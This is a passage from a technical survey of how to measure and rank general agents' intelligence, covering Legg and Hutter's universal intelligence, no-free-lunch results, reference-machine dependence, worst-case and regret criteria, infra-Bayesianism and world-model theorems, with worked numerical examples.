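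Each environment defines the agent's goal through rewards. In each round it sends the agent an observation and a number, the reward, and the agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible. A chess game that rewards winning and one that rewards losing are therefore two different environments. Describing the goal adds to $K$, so tasks with complicated goals get less weight. Legg and Hutter concede that a separate goal system would be more accurate, since the universe contains no rewards until something interprets its state as good or bad, but they include the goal in the environment for convenience.

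### The case for favouring simple environments

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many computable environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has only its past observations, and many hypotheses fit them. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Legg and Hutter want a test in which answering 10 does well on average.

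The intelligent choice can still turn out badly in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty \$10 notes on a table and points to them one by one, asking "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the note and each "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", and the questioner, who had planned this from the start, shoots the player. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer. A game in which the questioner keeps paying takes fewer bits to describe than one in which the questioner shoots the player at the thirteenth note, so it has more weight, and "yes" gains more on average than it loses.

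Universal intelligence therefore measures how good an agent's bets are when simple worlds are more probable. The game with the gun is a trap, and an agent can fall into any number of complicated traps without losing much of its score.

Doing well in many environments also counts for more than excelling in one. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays superbly in one environment that takes many bits to describe and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. A program that looks further ahead ranks higher still. For example, in one environment an agent gets a small reward for each round it rests at the bottom of a playground slide. Climbing brings no reward, but sliding down afterwards brings a much larger one. Over two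 rounds, climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting, but the program with the table considers only the next reward and usually rests.

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest score. It begins with the probabilities $2^{-K(\mu)}$, updates them on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because no program can compute $K$ in general.

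### When every method gets the same average

A finite set of problems can be weighted equally, but the resulting average can be useless. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves this for methods that search for a good value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time.

Suppose three points each have a hidden value of 0 or 1, and a method checks two of them and scores the best value it finds. There are eight possible functions from points to values. Whichever point the method checks first, four of the functions have a 1 there. Of the other four, two have a 1 at whichever point it checks next. So every method scores 1 on six of the eight functions, for an average of 0.75, however it chooses its points. The general proof works the same way. Among all the functions that agree with what a method has seen so far, every value is equally common at each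 unchecked point, so past results don't help predict the next one.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The number of points and the number of possible values are both finite.
- All functions are equally likely.
- Methods never check a point twice, or repeated checks don't count.
- The score depends only on the values the method found.

Under these conditions, a method that climbs towards higher values does no better on average than one that descends, even when the aim is to find the maximum. If a method beats random search on some functions, it must do worse on the rest. The second condition is stricter than necessary, because the result also holds if the values at different points are independent draws from the same distribution, or if the functions are all the rearrangements of one fixed list of values.

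Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence, because their weights are unequal. That is correct, but Wolpert and Macready had already warned that unequal probabilities don't justify a particular method unless one knows how they are unequal and chooses the method to match. In Wolpert and Macready's geometric version of the theorem, expected performance measures how closely a method is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it faces. Universal intelligence measures alignment with $2^{-K}$, so anyone who calls it general ability has to argue that these are the right weights.

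Methods with equal averages can still differ. Suppose two methods score as follows on three functions:

| | First function | Second function | Third function | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Method Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

X beats Y by 0.6 on the first function, while Y never beats X by more than 0.3. Wolpert and Macready called this a head-to-head minimax distinction. They constructed an example with three points and three possible values, in which one method scores 2 and the other 0 on some function, and no function gives the reverse scores. They didn't know how common such pairs of methods are, but they proved that the asymmetry can arise only if the two methods check some of the same points.

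Both methods have the same minimum in the table because, for methods that make no random choices, the theorem fixes how often each score occurs, not only the mean. The worst-case criterion therefore can't separate them either. A head-to-head comparison can still reveal a difference because it subtracts one method's score from the other's on each function before taking the extreme. Regret similarly subtracts a method's score from the best attainable score on each function.

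The fourth condition can fail when a method is scored by its worst case. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* considers players who train a champion for a game and then judge it by the worst reply an opponent could make. Suppose training has covered every reply to one move, and the worst of them pays 0.5. Once some reply to another move pays only 0.3, more tests of that second move can't make it the better choice. A training method that skips those tests does better, averaged over all possible games, than one that runs them. The theorem doesn't hold here because the champion's final score depends on replies that weren't tried in training. Methods can therefore differ in their average over all problems when the score on each problem is itself a worst case.

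### The same result for goals

Something similar happens when the environment stays fixed and the goal varies. Suppose chance draws the agent's utility function $u$ and nobody tells the agent which one it has. Suppose also that the draw is symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. Every outcome then has the same average utility, $m$. Since the agent doesn't know $u$, its policy leads to each outcome $x$ with a probability $p_\pi(x)$ that is the same for every $u$. Its average score is

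$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\sum_x p_\pi(x)\,u(x)\Big] = \sum_x p_\pi(x)\,\mathbb{E}_u[u(x)] = m\sum_x p_\pi(x) = m$$

If every outcome has the same average utility $m$ across goals, every policy also averages $m$. For example, if three outcomes have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 in random order, an agent with complete control that always brings about the first outcome averages 0.5, and so does an agent that acts at random. The derivation uses only the equal averages, so the distribution over goals need not be fully symmetric.

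The result changes if the agent knows its goal. With the same three utilities, an agent that can bring about any of the outcomes scores 1 on every goal. One that can reach only two averages 0.83, and one limited to a single outcome still averages 0.5. For agents that know their goal and choose well, an average over symmetric goals measures how much choice they have.

In Legg and Hutter's setup the agent is in between, because it has to learn the goal from its rewards. Suppose the agent chooses one of the three outcomes in each of ten rounds and receives that outcome's utility as its reward. If it tries each outcome once and then repeats the best, it collects 1.5 in the first three rounds and 7 in the rest, or 0.85 per round. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the agent gains by repeating a choice and the theorem applies only when choices are never repeated.

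Learning helps here only because the goal stays the same from round to round. If rewards could depend in any way on everything that has happened so far, and all such patterns were equally likely, one round's reward would not help predict the next, and every policy would again average 0.5. The $2^{-K}$ weighting makes learning useful because it favors patterns with short descriptions, and patterns that persist usually have short descriptions.

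An agent with a goal of its own scores poorly on this measure, however skilfully it pursues that goal. A mouse that always runs away from cheese would get a very low score in an environment that rewards getting cheese. One could instead measure how well an agent acquires things that help with almost any goal, such as energy, resources and knowledge, which writers on AI call convergent instrumental goals. One could then look for agents' own goals by comparing the behaviour of agents that acquire these things equally well.

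This would treat the mouse more fairly, but the score would still depend partly on the goal. A very impatient agent has little use for resources that take years to become useful, and an agent that wants to shut itself down as quickly as possible has even less. Both would score low because their goals are unusual, even if they were good at achieving them. It is also unclear how to score a system that only answers single questions and has no occasion to gather resources. The proposal still involves averaging over goals, because someone must decide which goals are typical before calling a resource useful for almost all of them.

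### How much depends on the machine

The weights matter because a small change in them can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with four tasks, agent A averages 0.933 on T1 to T3 and scores 0.10 on T4, while B scores 0.70 and 0.60. If T4 carries weight $w$ and the other three share the rest equally, the totals are

$$\text{A: } 0.933(1-w) + 0.10w \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.70(1-w) + 0.60w$$

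B ranks above A when $w$ exceeds 7/22 (about 32%). Now suppose the weights come from program lengths, and T1, T2 and T3 take the same number of bits to describe.

| Description of T4 | Weight of T4 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit longer than the others | 14% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Equally long | 25% | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| One bit shorter | 40% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

A single bit is enough to put B ahead, and changing the reference machine can easily change the lengths by more than that. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator program, so $K$ changes by at most the translator's length. A change of 20 bits is negligible for an object that takes a billion bits to describe, but because the weights are powers of two, it can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, adds that the shortest descriptions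 carry most of the total weight, and the bound is least informative for these. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the machine.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how bad this can get. Its proofs start with any weighting and move most of the weight onto one specially designed environment. All the others keep some weight, so the new weighting still covers every computable environment, and using it amounts to choosing a different machine.

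First, the best agent under one weighting can be among the worst under another. For example, an environment could give no reward at all to any agent that starts with AIXI's first action, and the full reward to any agent that starts differently. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and all environments share the remaining 1% in their original proportions, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

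Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can also score close to the maximum with some choice of weights. If 99% of the weight is on an environment that gives reward only as long as the agent follows that policy, the policy scores at least 0.99, so no other policy can beat it by more than 0.01.

A third result concerns the machine that defines AIXI's prior beliefs, which can differ from the one used to score it. Leike and Hutter give the agent a "dogmatic prior", which makes it nearly certain that if it ever departs from a particular policy, it will never receive reward again. While it follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see if this belief were false, so experience never weakens the belief. It departs from the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it. If the policy is close to the worst possible one, an AIXI with this prior also scores close to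 the minimum.

One weighting even gives every policy the same average score. Suppose only the first $m$ rounds count and the agent has two actions. Leike and Hutter make every program on the new machine begin with $m$ arbitrary bits, one for each round, which decide whether to swap the agent's action for the other one. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so choosing actions at random does as well as any other policy. This weakens Legg and Hutter's reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, because the policies tie even though the weights are unequal.

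### Could a natural machine settle it?

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also found that the order of their simple examples, such as the table-keeper and the program that looks further ahead, did not depend much on the machine. If one could define a natural machine, the extreme cases might not matter.

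Nobody yet has a satisfactory definition of the best machines. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines imitate each other. One can picture his idea as a random walk between machines, which is more likely to move from one to another when the program that lets one imitate the other is short. The best machines are those where the walk spends most of its time. But Leike and Hutter report that the walk never settles into stable proportions.

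We could also accept only machines with short translators to and from some agreed machine. This leaves open which machine to agree on, and it may not exclude much. Leike and Hutter's bounds imply that a dogmatic machine needs just 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs if its agent departs from the enforced policy only when it expects a value below 0.01. The translator in the other direction must include the enforced policy, but it can still be short if that policy is as simple as "do nothing". The machine on which all policies tie is easier to exclude, because it needs $m$ extra bits, and $m$ is large if the agent has a long lifetime.

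Symmetry probably offers better protection. In most programming languages, an environment that rewards always going left takes about as many bits to describe as one that rewards always going right, so neither habit has an advantage. Leike and Hutter mention that a suitably symmetric weighting gives an agent that acts at random a score of exactly 0.5. Such symmetry would rule out the crudest constructions, but it wouldn't settle a close comparison like the one between A and B.

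Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, describes a distortion that would be harder to notice. A machine could make the descriptions of all environments whose first observation is an odd number so long that these environments get little weight in the average. An agent that performs very well after an even number and very badly after an odd one would lose almost nothing from its score.

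Alexander's own proposal uses no numerical weights. It applies to deterministic agents and environments, and treats each environment as a voter that backs whichever agent earns more reward in it. The size of the difference in reward doesn't count, because every environment has an otherwise identical counterpart that multiplies all rewards by 10,000.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy dominates another over all computable environments, so the election still needs a rule to decide it. Alexander's rule specifies which sets of environments are winning sets. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, the overlap of two winning sets wins, and exactly one of any set and its complement wins. Mathematicians call such a collection of winning sets an ultrafilter, and it always gives a complete ranking without cycles. However, nobody can write an ultrafilter down explicitly unless a single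 environment determines the whole ranking. Different ultrafilters also rank agents differently, so choosing one is no easier than choosing a machine.

### Weighting by difficulty

Even with an agreed reference machine, a few simple environments may determine nearly the whole score. Hernández-Orallo reports this as an existing criticism of the $2^{-K}$ weighting and shows that its strength depends on how programs are encoded. If there is only one program of each length, the ten shortest carry 99.9% of the weight. If programs are strings of 4-bit characters, with one character reserved to mark the end, programs of at most 11 characters carry half the weight. With 12-bit characters, that limit rises to about 2,800 characters. The weight can be spread over much longer programs, but it must eventually fall as length increases.

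When only a few environments matter, an agent can score well by memorizing actions. Alexander proves that in any single deterministic environment, an agent that ignores its observations can match any other agent by repeating that agent's actions. For a handful of such environments, an agent would need little more than a list of actions for each and a way to recognize which one it is in. Leike and Hutter prove that if later rewards count for less, an agent can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by using a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period.

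Hernández-Orallo's remedy is to weight tasks by how hard they are to do well, instead of by how long they take to describe. He builds on the C-test, a set of letter sequences of the kind found in IQ tests. For example, a, d, g, j continues with m and has difficulty 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has difficulty 12. In these puzzles the task and its solution have the same complexity, because the rule that produces the sequence also continues it. In interactive tasks the two complexities can differ greatly. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent can do well without using any of the environment's long description.

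Hernández-Orallo therefore defines a task's difficulty $h$ by the simplest policy that does acceptably well, counting both the length of its program and, on a logarithmic scale, its running time. He then averages scores within each level of difficulty and gives each level its own weight $w(h)$:

$$\Psi(\pi) = \sum_h w(h) \sum_{\mu \text{ of difficulty } h} p(\mu \mid h)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $p(\mu \mid h)$ is the weight of a task within its level. If all levels count equally, an agent that solves everything up to level 20 and nothing beyond scores twice as much as one that stops at level 10. In the running example, suppose T1 to T3 belong to one level and T4 to a harder one. T4 then carries half the weight, and B leads by 0.65 to 0.52.

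Agents with the same total can still differ in reliability. An agent that always succeeds up to level 10 and then always fails gets the same total as one that succeeds half the time up to level 20. Hernández-Orallo suggests plotting performance against difficulty, which shows the difference, and leaves the evaluator to decide whether failing easy tasks is worse than failing hard ones.

"Acceptably" also needs a threshold. Hernández-Orallo considers avoiding a threshold by dividing each policy's length by its reward and taking the lowest ratio as the difficulty. In his illustration, a 1-bit policy that earns 0.42 has a ratio of 2.38, while a 2-bit policy that earns 0.78 has a ratio of 2.56, so the lower-scoring policy would set the difficulty. Requiring the best attainable score avoids this problem, but that score may be hard to calculate.

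With equal weights for all levels, the total is finite only if performance falls fast enough as tasks get harder. An agent that scores 0.1 by luck at every level would have an infinite total.

The choice of reference machine affects difficulty levels less than it affects weights under $2^{-K}$. Counting only program length, a 20-bit translator can move a task by at most 20 levels, but it could change the task's weight under $2^{-K}$ by a factor of about a million. The choice of machine can still matter through $p(\mu \mid h)$. Infinitely many environments reward the policy "always go left" and differ in details that don't affect the reward. They can't all have equal weight within their level, so whoever defines the measure must either restrict the class of environments or choose unequal weights again.

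## What does a worst-case score measure, and over which environments?

An average over environments needs weights, and a small change in the weights can reverse a ranking. The worst-case criterion needs only a class of environments. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions on it in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In his setting, someone must choose a rule for acting on data without knowing the true state of the world. Wald judged each rule by the largest expected loss it could bring in any state, and looked for the rule that makes this maximum as small as possible. With scores in place of losses, his rule becomes *maximin*. Over a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments, it picks the policy with the highest minimum score:

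$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} V^\pi_\mu$$

Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's theory in 1951, proposed first subtracting the loss that nobody could have avoided. What remains is regret, and *minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \left(V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu\right)$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the best attainable score. To rank existing agents, one needs only the inner minimum or maximum. In the running example, the largest regrets are 0.30 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.55 for A, so both rules put B first, C second and A last.

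Rankings by minimum score and by regret can differ when one task is hard for every agent. Suppose we add a fifth task on which no policy can score above 0.12, and C scores 0.10, A 0.08 and B 0.05. B now has the lowest minimum score, so it drops from first place to last because of a difference of a few hundredths. The regret ranking stays the same, because no agent's regret on the new task exceeds 0.07.

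### When the class contains every environment

Maximin can't distinguish between agents over all computable environments, because these include an extreme version of the fifth task. As Leike and Hutter note, an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever is computable. Every agent scores 0 there, so every agent has a minimum score of 0. Regret avoids this problem because the best attainable score in that environment is also 0. Every agent therefore has a regret of 0 there, and the comparison depends on the other environments.

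Traps cause a problem that regret doesn't remove. Several of Leike and Hutter's proofs use environments in which the first action settles everything, and the same device gives a lower bound on regret. Suppose there are $n$ actions and $n$ environments. Environment $i$ gives the full score of 1 if the agent's first action is $i$, and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does later. The agent has no information before it acts, so its policy takes action $i$ first with a probability $p_i$ that is the same in all the environments. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of them, say $p_j$, is no larger than $1/n$. In environment $j$ the best attainable score is 1 and the agent scores $p_j$, so

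$$\max_i \text{regret}_i \ \ge\ 1 - p_j \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

With ten actions, every policy has a regret of at least 0.9 in some environment. Choosing at random has a worst-case regret of exactly 0.9, while always starting with the same action has a worst-case regret of 1.

Not knowing the environment isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose environment $i$ instead gives a reward of 1 in every round in which the agent takes action $i$. The agent can then try the ten actions in turn and stay with the one that gives the reward. It misses the reward in at most nine rounds, so its regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 0.009 per round.

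Worst-case regret can be close to 1 even when the agent has only two actions. An environment can require a particular sequence of $k$ opening moves. There are $2^k$ such sequences, so every policy has regret of at least $1 - 2^{-k}$ in at least one of these environments, which exceeds 0.999 for ten moves. Over all computable environments, every policy's regret therefore gets arbitrarily close to 1, and minimax regret gives all agents the same score, just as maximin does.

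### Forgiving past mistakes

One solution is to judge an agent only on what it can still achieve. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best attainable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero, which allows large mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

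Neither standard penalizes an agent for entering a trap. An agent in a trap does badly, but no policy could do better from there, so the gap is zero. Leike and Hutter object that an agent could meet the weak standard by seeking out traps where the best policy is simple, even if they offer little reward.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually makes every possible event either happen or become inaccessible, provided that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to obtain nearly maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, but an advanced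 agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary capacity before it could no longer harm itself.

The proof relies on the agent having to keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action 50 times in one kind of situation and then never again, although the situation keeps recurring. Another computable environment behaves identically up to that point but gives maximal reward forever after the 51st try. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes the 51st try in the second one either, and it keeps falling short of optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment therefore can't stop after any finite number of tries. If each try of some dangerous action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and with unlimited tries it is zero. Nearly the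 same result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that destruction need only stop being *regularly* accessible.

Leike and Hutter list strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Inq that achieves it when later rewards count for steadily less. The results probably differ because Leike and Hutter define policies as deterministic, while Inq explores at random.

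AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and in this light that seems sensible. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 after that, but the agent assigns a 50% chance that the switch never happens. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile. But if it still gives 0 in round 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is below 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so an agent that maximizes expected reward stops trying.

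Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, which it does less and less often. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor. This replaces the best attainable score with the score the mentor actually achieves, but it requires trusting the mentor to avoid disasters.

### Ranges for the transition probabilities

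Worst-case scores taken over every environment don't distinguish between agents. They are informative only for a stated class of environments, which can be defined in several ways.

Engineers often start from a model such as a *Markov decision process*, in which the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the present state and the action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with sets of possible values and scores a policy by the least favourable choice from the sets. Say the motorway gets the driver to the airport on time with a probability between 0.60 and 0.95, and the back streets with a probability between 0.70 and 0.80. The motorway has the higher midpoint (0.775 against 0.75), but the back streets have the higher worst-case score (0.70 against 0.60).

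Cohen and colleagues list this method among the approaches to safe exploration, with the ranges taken from confidence intervals. A worst-case score then depends on how much data the evaluator has. If a driver arrives on time in 9 of 10 trips on a road, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.55. If the driver arrives on time in 900 of 1,000 trips, the lower end is 0.88, although the observed success rate is the same.

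The sets can also make the worst-case score too low. Suppose a trip crosses two bridges, each clear with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Taking the worst value for each bridge separately gives a 0.36 probability that both are clear. But if traffic that avoids one bridge always crowds onto the other, so that the two probabilities sum to 1.5, the worst case is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Separate sets include the impossible case where both probabilities are 0.6, but they make the calculation easy, because one can work backwards from the destination and take the worst value at each step.

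### Sets of probability distributions

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the general form in 1989. In their *maxmin expected utility*, an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows how this works. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability at least 1/3, and a bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability exactly 2/3, so the rule favours the latter. Suppose someone then draws a ball, reveals that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent choose between red and black. The probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the rule now favours red. An agent that switches to red has in effect taken the bet on "red or yellow", and its guarantee falls from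 2/3 to 1/3.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *infra-Bayesianism*, which extends the use of sets of distributions to agents that learn over time, has to deal with this problem. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Kosoy explains that updating each distribution separately can make an agent abandon the plan it judged best in advance. The agent can avoid this by carrying forward the utility expected in the branches that did not occur. If there are $y$ yellow balls, the agent that has planned for both branches adds the $y/90$ it would have won on yellow. Black then keeps its total of 2/3, red still has a worst case of 1/3, and the agent sticks to its plan. A worst-case score therefore applies to a whole policy, and an agent that recalculates the worst case at every step may get a lower score.

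Kosoy's motive is that the real world is too complex to appear among any agent's hypotheses. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit might be 0 while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to all the bits, including those it cannot predict. A set of distributions can specify the even-numbered bits and leave the odd-numbered ones unspecified.

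### Basins of attraction

One can also fix a required score and find the class of environments on which an agent reaches it, rather than fix the class and find the lowest score. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) in effect does this by defining an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way. If reaching the target scores 1 and missing it scores 0, the basin is the class of starting points on which the worst-case score is 1. With a required score of 0.60, B's class contains all four tasks and A's contains only T1, T2 and T3.

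Flint contrasts this with Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on how improbable the final outcome was. For Flint, a team building a house counts as an optimizing system because the builders will replace a wall if somebody removes it. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push. Adding a robot that moves the ball toward the bottom makes the basin larger, because the ball can then also get past barriers. Every basin has an edge, though. A self-driving car can recover from being moved to another street but not from arbitrary changes to its computer's memory.

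Finding the edge of a basin takes care, as one of the essay's examples shows. A short program computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess, and it recovers if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. The essay gives the basin as every number the computer can represent. With the code as printed, starting points between 0 and about 15.8 lead to 1.414, but a start at −1 leads to −1.414, a start at 0 stays there, and from a start at 30 the guesses grow without limit. The worst-case score over the stated basin is therefore 0, because some starting points in it don't lead to 1.414.

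The size of a basin also depends on how the system is described. Adding variables that reset to zero at every step can make the basin arbitrarily large without making the system any better at its task. Comparing two agents by their basins is safer when one basin contains the other.

### Programs that a machine can run

Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy, even if no real machine can run it. For example, a policy that always chooses the best chess move exists, but no computer could find those moves in the time allowed. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore compare programs only with other programs that the same machine can run. A program is *bounded optimal* if none of the others has a higher expected score over the given distribution of environments.

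This standard is often too strict to prove, so they also define a looser one, modelled on the way computer scientists compare algorithms. It lets the program under test use a machine $k$ times faster than its rivals' machine. Write $M$ for the ordinary machine, $kM$ for the faster one, and $V^*(l, M, n)$ for the lowest score of program $l$ in any environment of complexity $n$. (The star here marks a minimum.) The program is *worst-case asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is some fixed $k$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and all sufficiently large $n$,

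$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ \ge\ V^*(l', M, n)$$

The average-case definition replaces these minimums with the expected score over the whole class of environments.

Russell and Subramanian use the worst-case definition and remark that the average-case one gives almost identical results. They don't prove this, but their main construction suggests why. It runs a series of programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping the best answer found so far. Suppose three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Running the first two in turn gives an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program reaches 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. Its answer is at least as good at every moment, so it scores at least as high whether one takes a minimum or an average. Also, in their simple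 model, the quality of an answer depends only on how long a method runs and not on the problem, so the worst case and the average are the same.

The agreement may not hold in other settings. The simplest version of quicksort sorts a randomly ordered list of $n$ items in time roughly proportional to $n \log n$, but takes time proportional to $n^2$ on a list that is already in order. It can pass an average-case test over random orders and still fail the worst-case test, because the gap between the two times grows with $n$ and no fixed increase in speed can make up for it. A faster machine also wouldn't help agent A on T4 if its low score there comes from a bad habit.

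### What a bound on every failure implies

A class can also consist of goals in a single environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) asks what an agent must know if its failures are bounded on every goal in such a class. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best attainable chance. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best attainable chance is 0.8, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

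Their theorem says that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and watch which half it pursues. For instance, to find out how often a lever opens a door, one could ask the agent to make the door open either at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times, and require a different first move for each option. Its first move indicates which outcome is more likely. Varying the threshold of 30 until the choice changes gives an estimate of the probability that a pull opens the door.

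| True probability $P$ | Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

An agent that fails often must still contain an accurate model if it can handle very deep goals to some extent. In the last row, however, the permitted error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can satisfy the bound and still treat a 1-in-100 event as impossible. A bound on failures therefore does not always guarantee that the agent knows about rare dangers.

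The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out traps. The agent must see the full state, have at least two actions and not choose at random. The depth must be greater than 1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy gives no information about the probabilities if the agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

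Richens and Everitt had earlier varied the environment instead of the goal. They showed that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. Planning for new goals in a fixed environment doesn't require this. If two quantities always change together, the agent needs to know how likely each combination is, but not which quantity causes the other to change. Doing well in the worst case over environments can therefore require more knowledge than doing well in the worst case over goals.

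Richens and colleagues also tested agents that break the theorem's main assumption, training them on random experience in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, however much it was trained, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average failure rate was much more informative. Agents with more training kept it low on deeper goals, and the average error in the extracted model fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as in the theorem.

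*World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by dropping the uniform bound, on the grounds that general agents don't perform equally well on everything. It still uses the worst case, but over a much smaller class of goals. For each transition, it constructs a set of at least $n$ goals that test that transition. If the agent is competent on those goals, its policy determines the transition's probability to within a stated error, even if the agent fails elsewhere.

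### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Worst-case scores are often criticized for ignoring how likely each environment is. B beats A on the worst-case criterion even if T4 comes up only once in a million tasks, though anyone who expects to face T1 to T3 nearly all the time would prefer A.

The pessimism of a worst-case score is sometimes accurate. In a zero-sum game, for example, the opponent is trying to bring about the agent's worst case, and Kosoy points out on AXRP that infra-Bayesian agents do as well as possible in such games. In other cases, one could leave unlikely environments out of the class, but then a small difference in likelihood can determine whether an environment is able to decide the ranking or has no effect on it.

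Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy herself calls "sort of pessimistic", softens the boundary by taking the minimum only within each hypothesis. If hypothesis $h$ has prior weight $w(h)$ and allows the set of distributions $C_h$, the value of a policy is

$$\sum_h w(h) \min_{\mu \in C_h} V^\pi_\mu$$

Suppose an agent must guess 100 bits one at a time, earning a point for each correct guess, and whoever produces the bits can't foresee the agent's coin tosses. One hypothesis is that the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the rest can be anything, while the other allows any sequence. Tossing a coin for every guess earns 50 points on average, whatever the sequence. The agent could instead guess 0 on even-numbered bits until one turns out to be 1, and toss a coin for all other guesses. This earns 75 points on average if the even-numbered bits are all 0, and an average of 49.5 in the worst case if they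 aren't.

Maximin over all sequences still favours the coin, but by only half a point. The infra-Bayesian value favours following the pattern once the pattern's hypothesis has a weight of about 2%. Testing the pattern carries little risk here because the agent loses only one guess before it notices its mistake. If the first wrong guess could end the game, testing a pattern would be much riskier, and the weight on each hypothesis would matter much more.

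## When can one agent be ranked above another without weights?

Dominance can rank two agents without a weighting, but it often leaves them unranked. Many writers call it *weak* dominance because, unlike strict dominance, it allows ties on some tasks. An agent is *Pareto optimal* within a group if no member dominates it.

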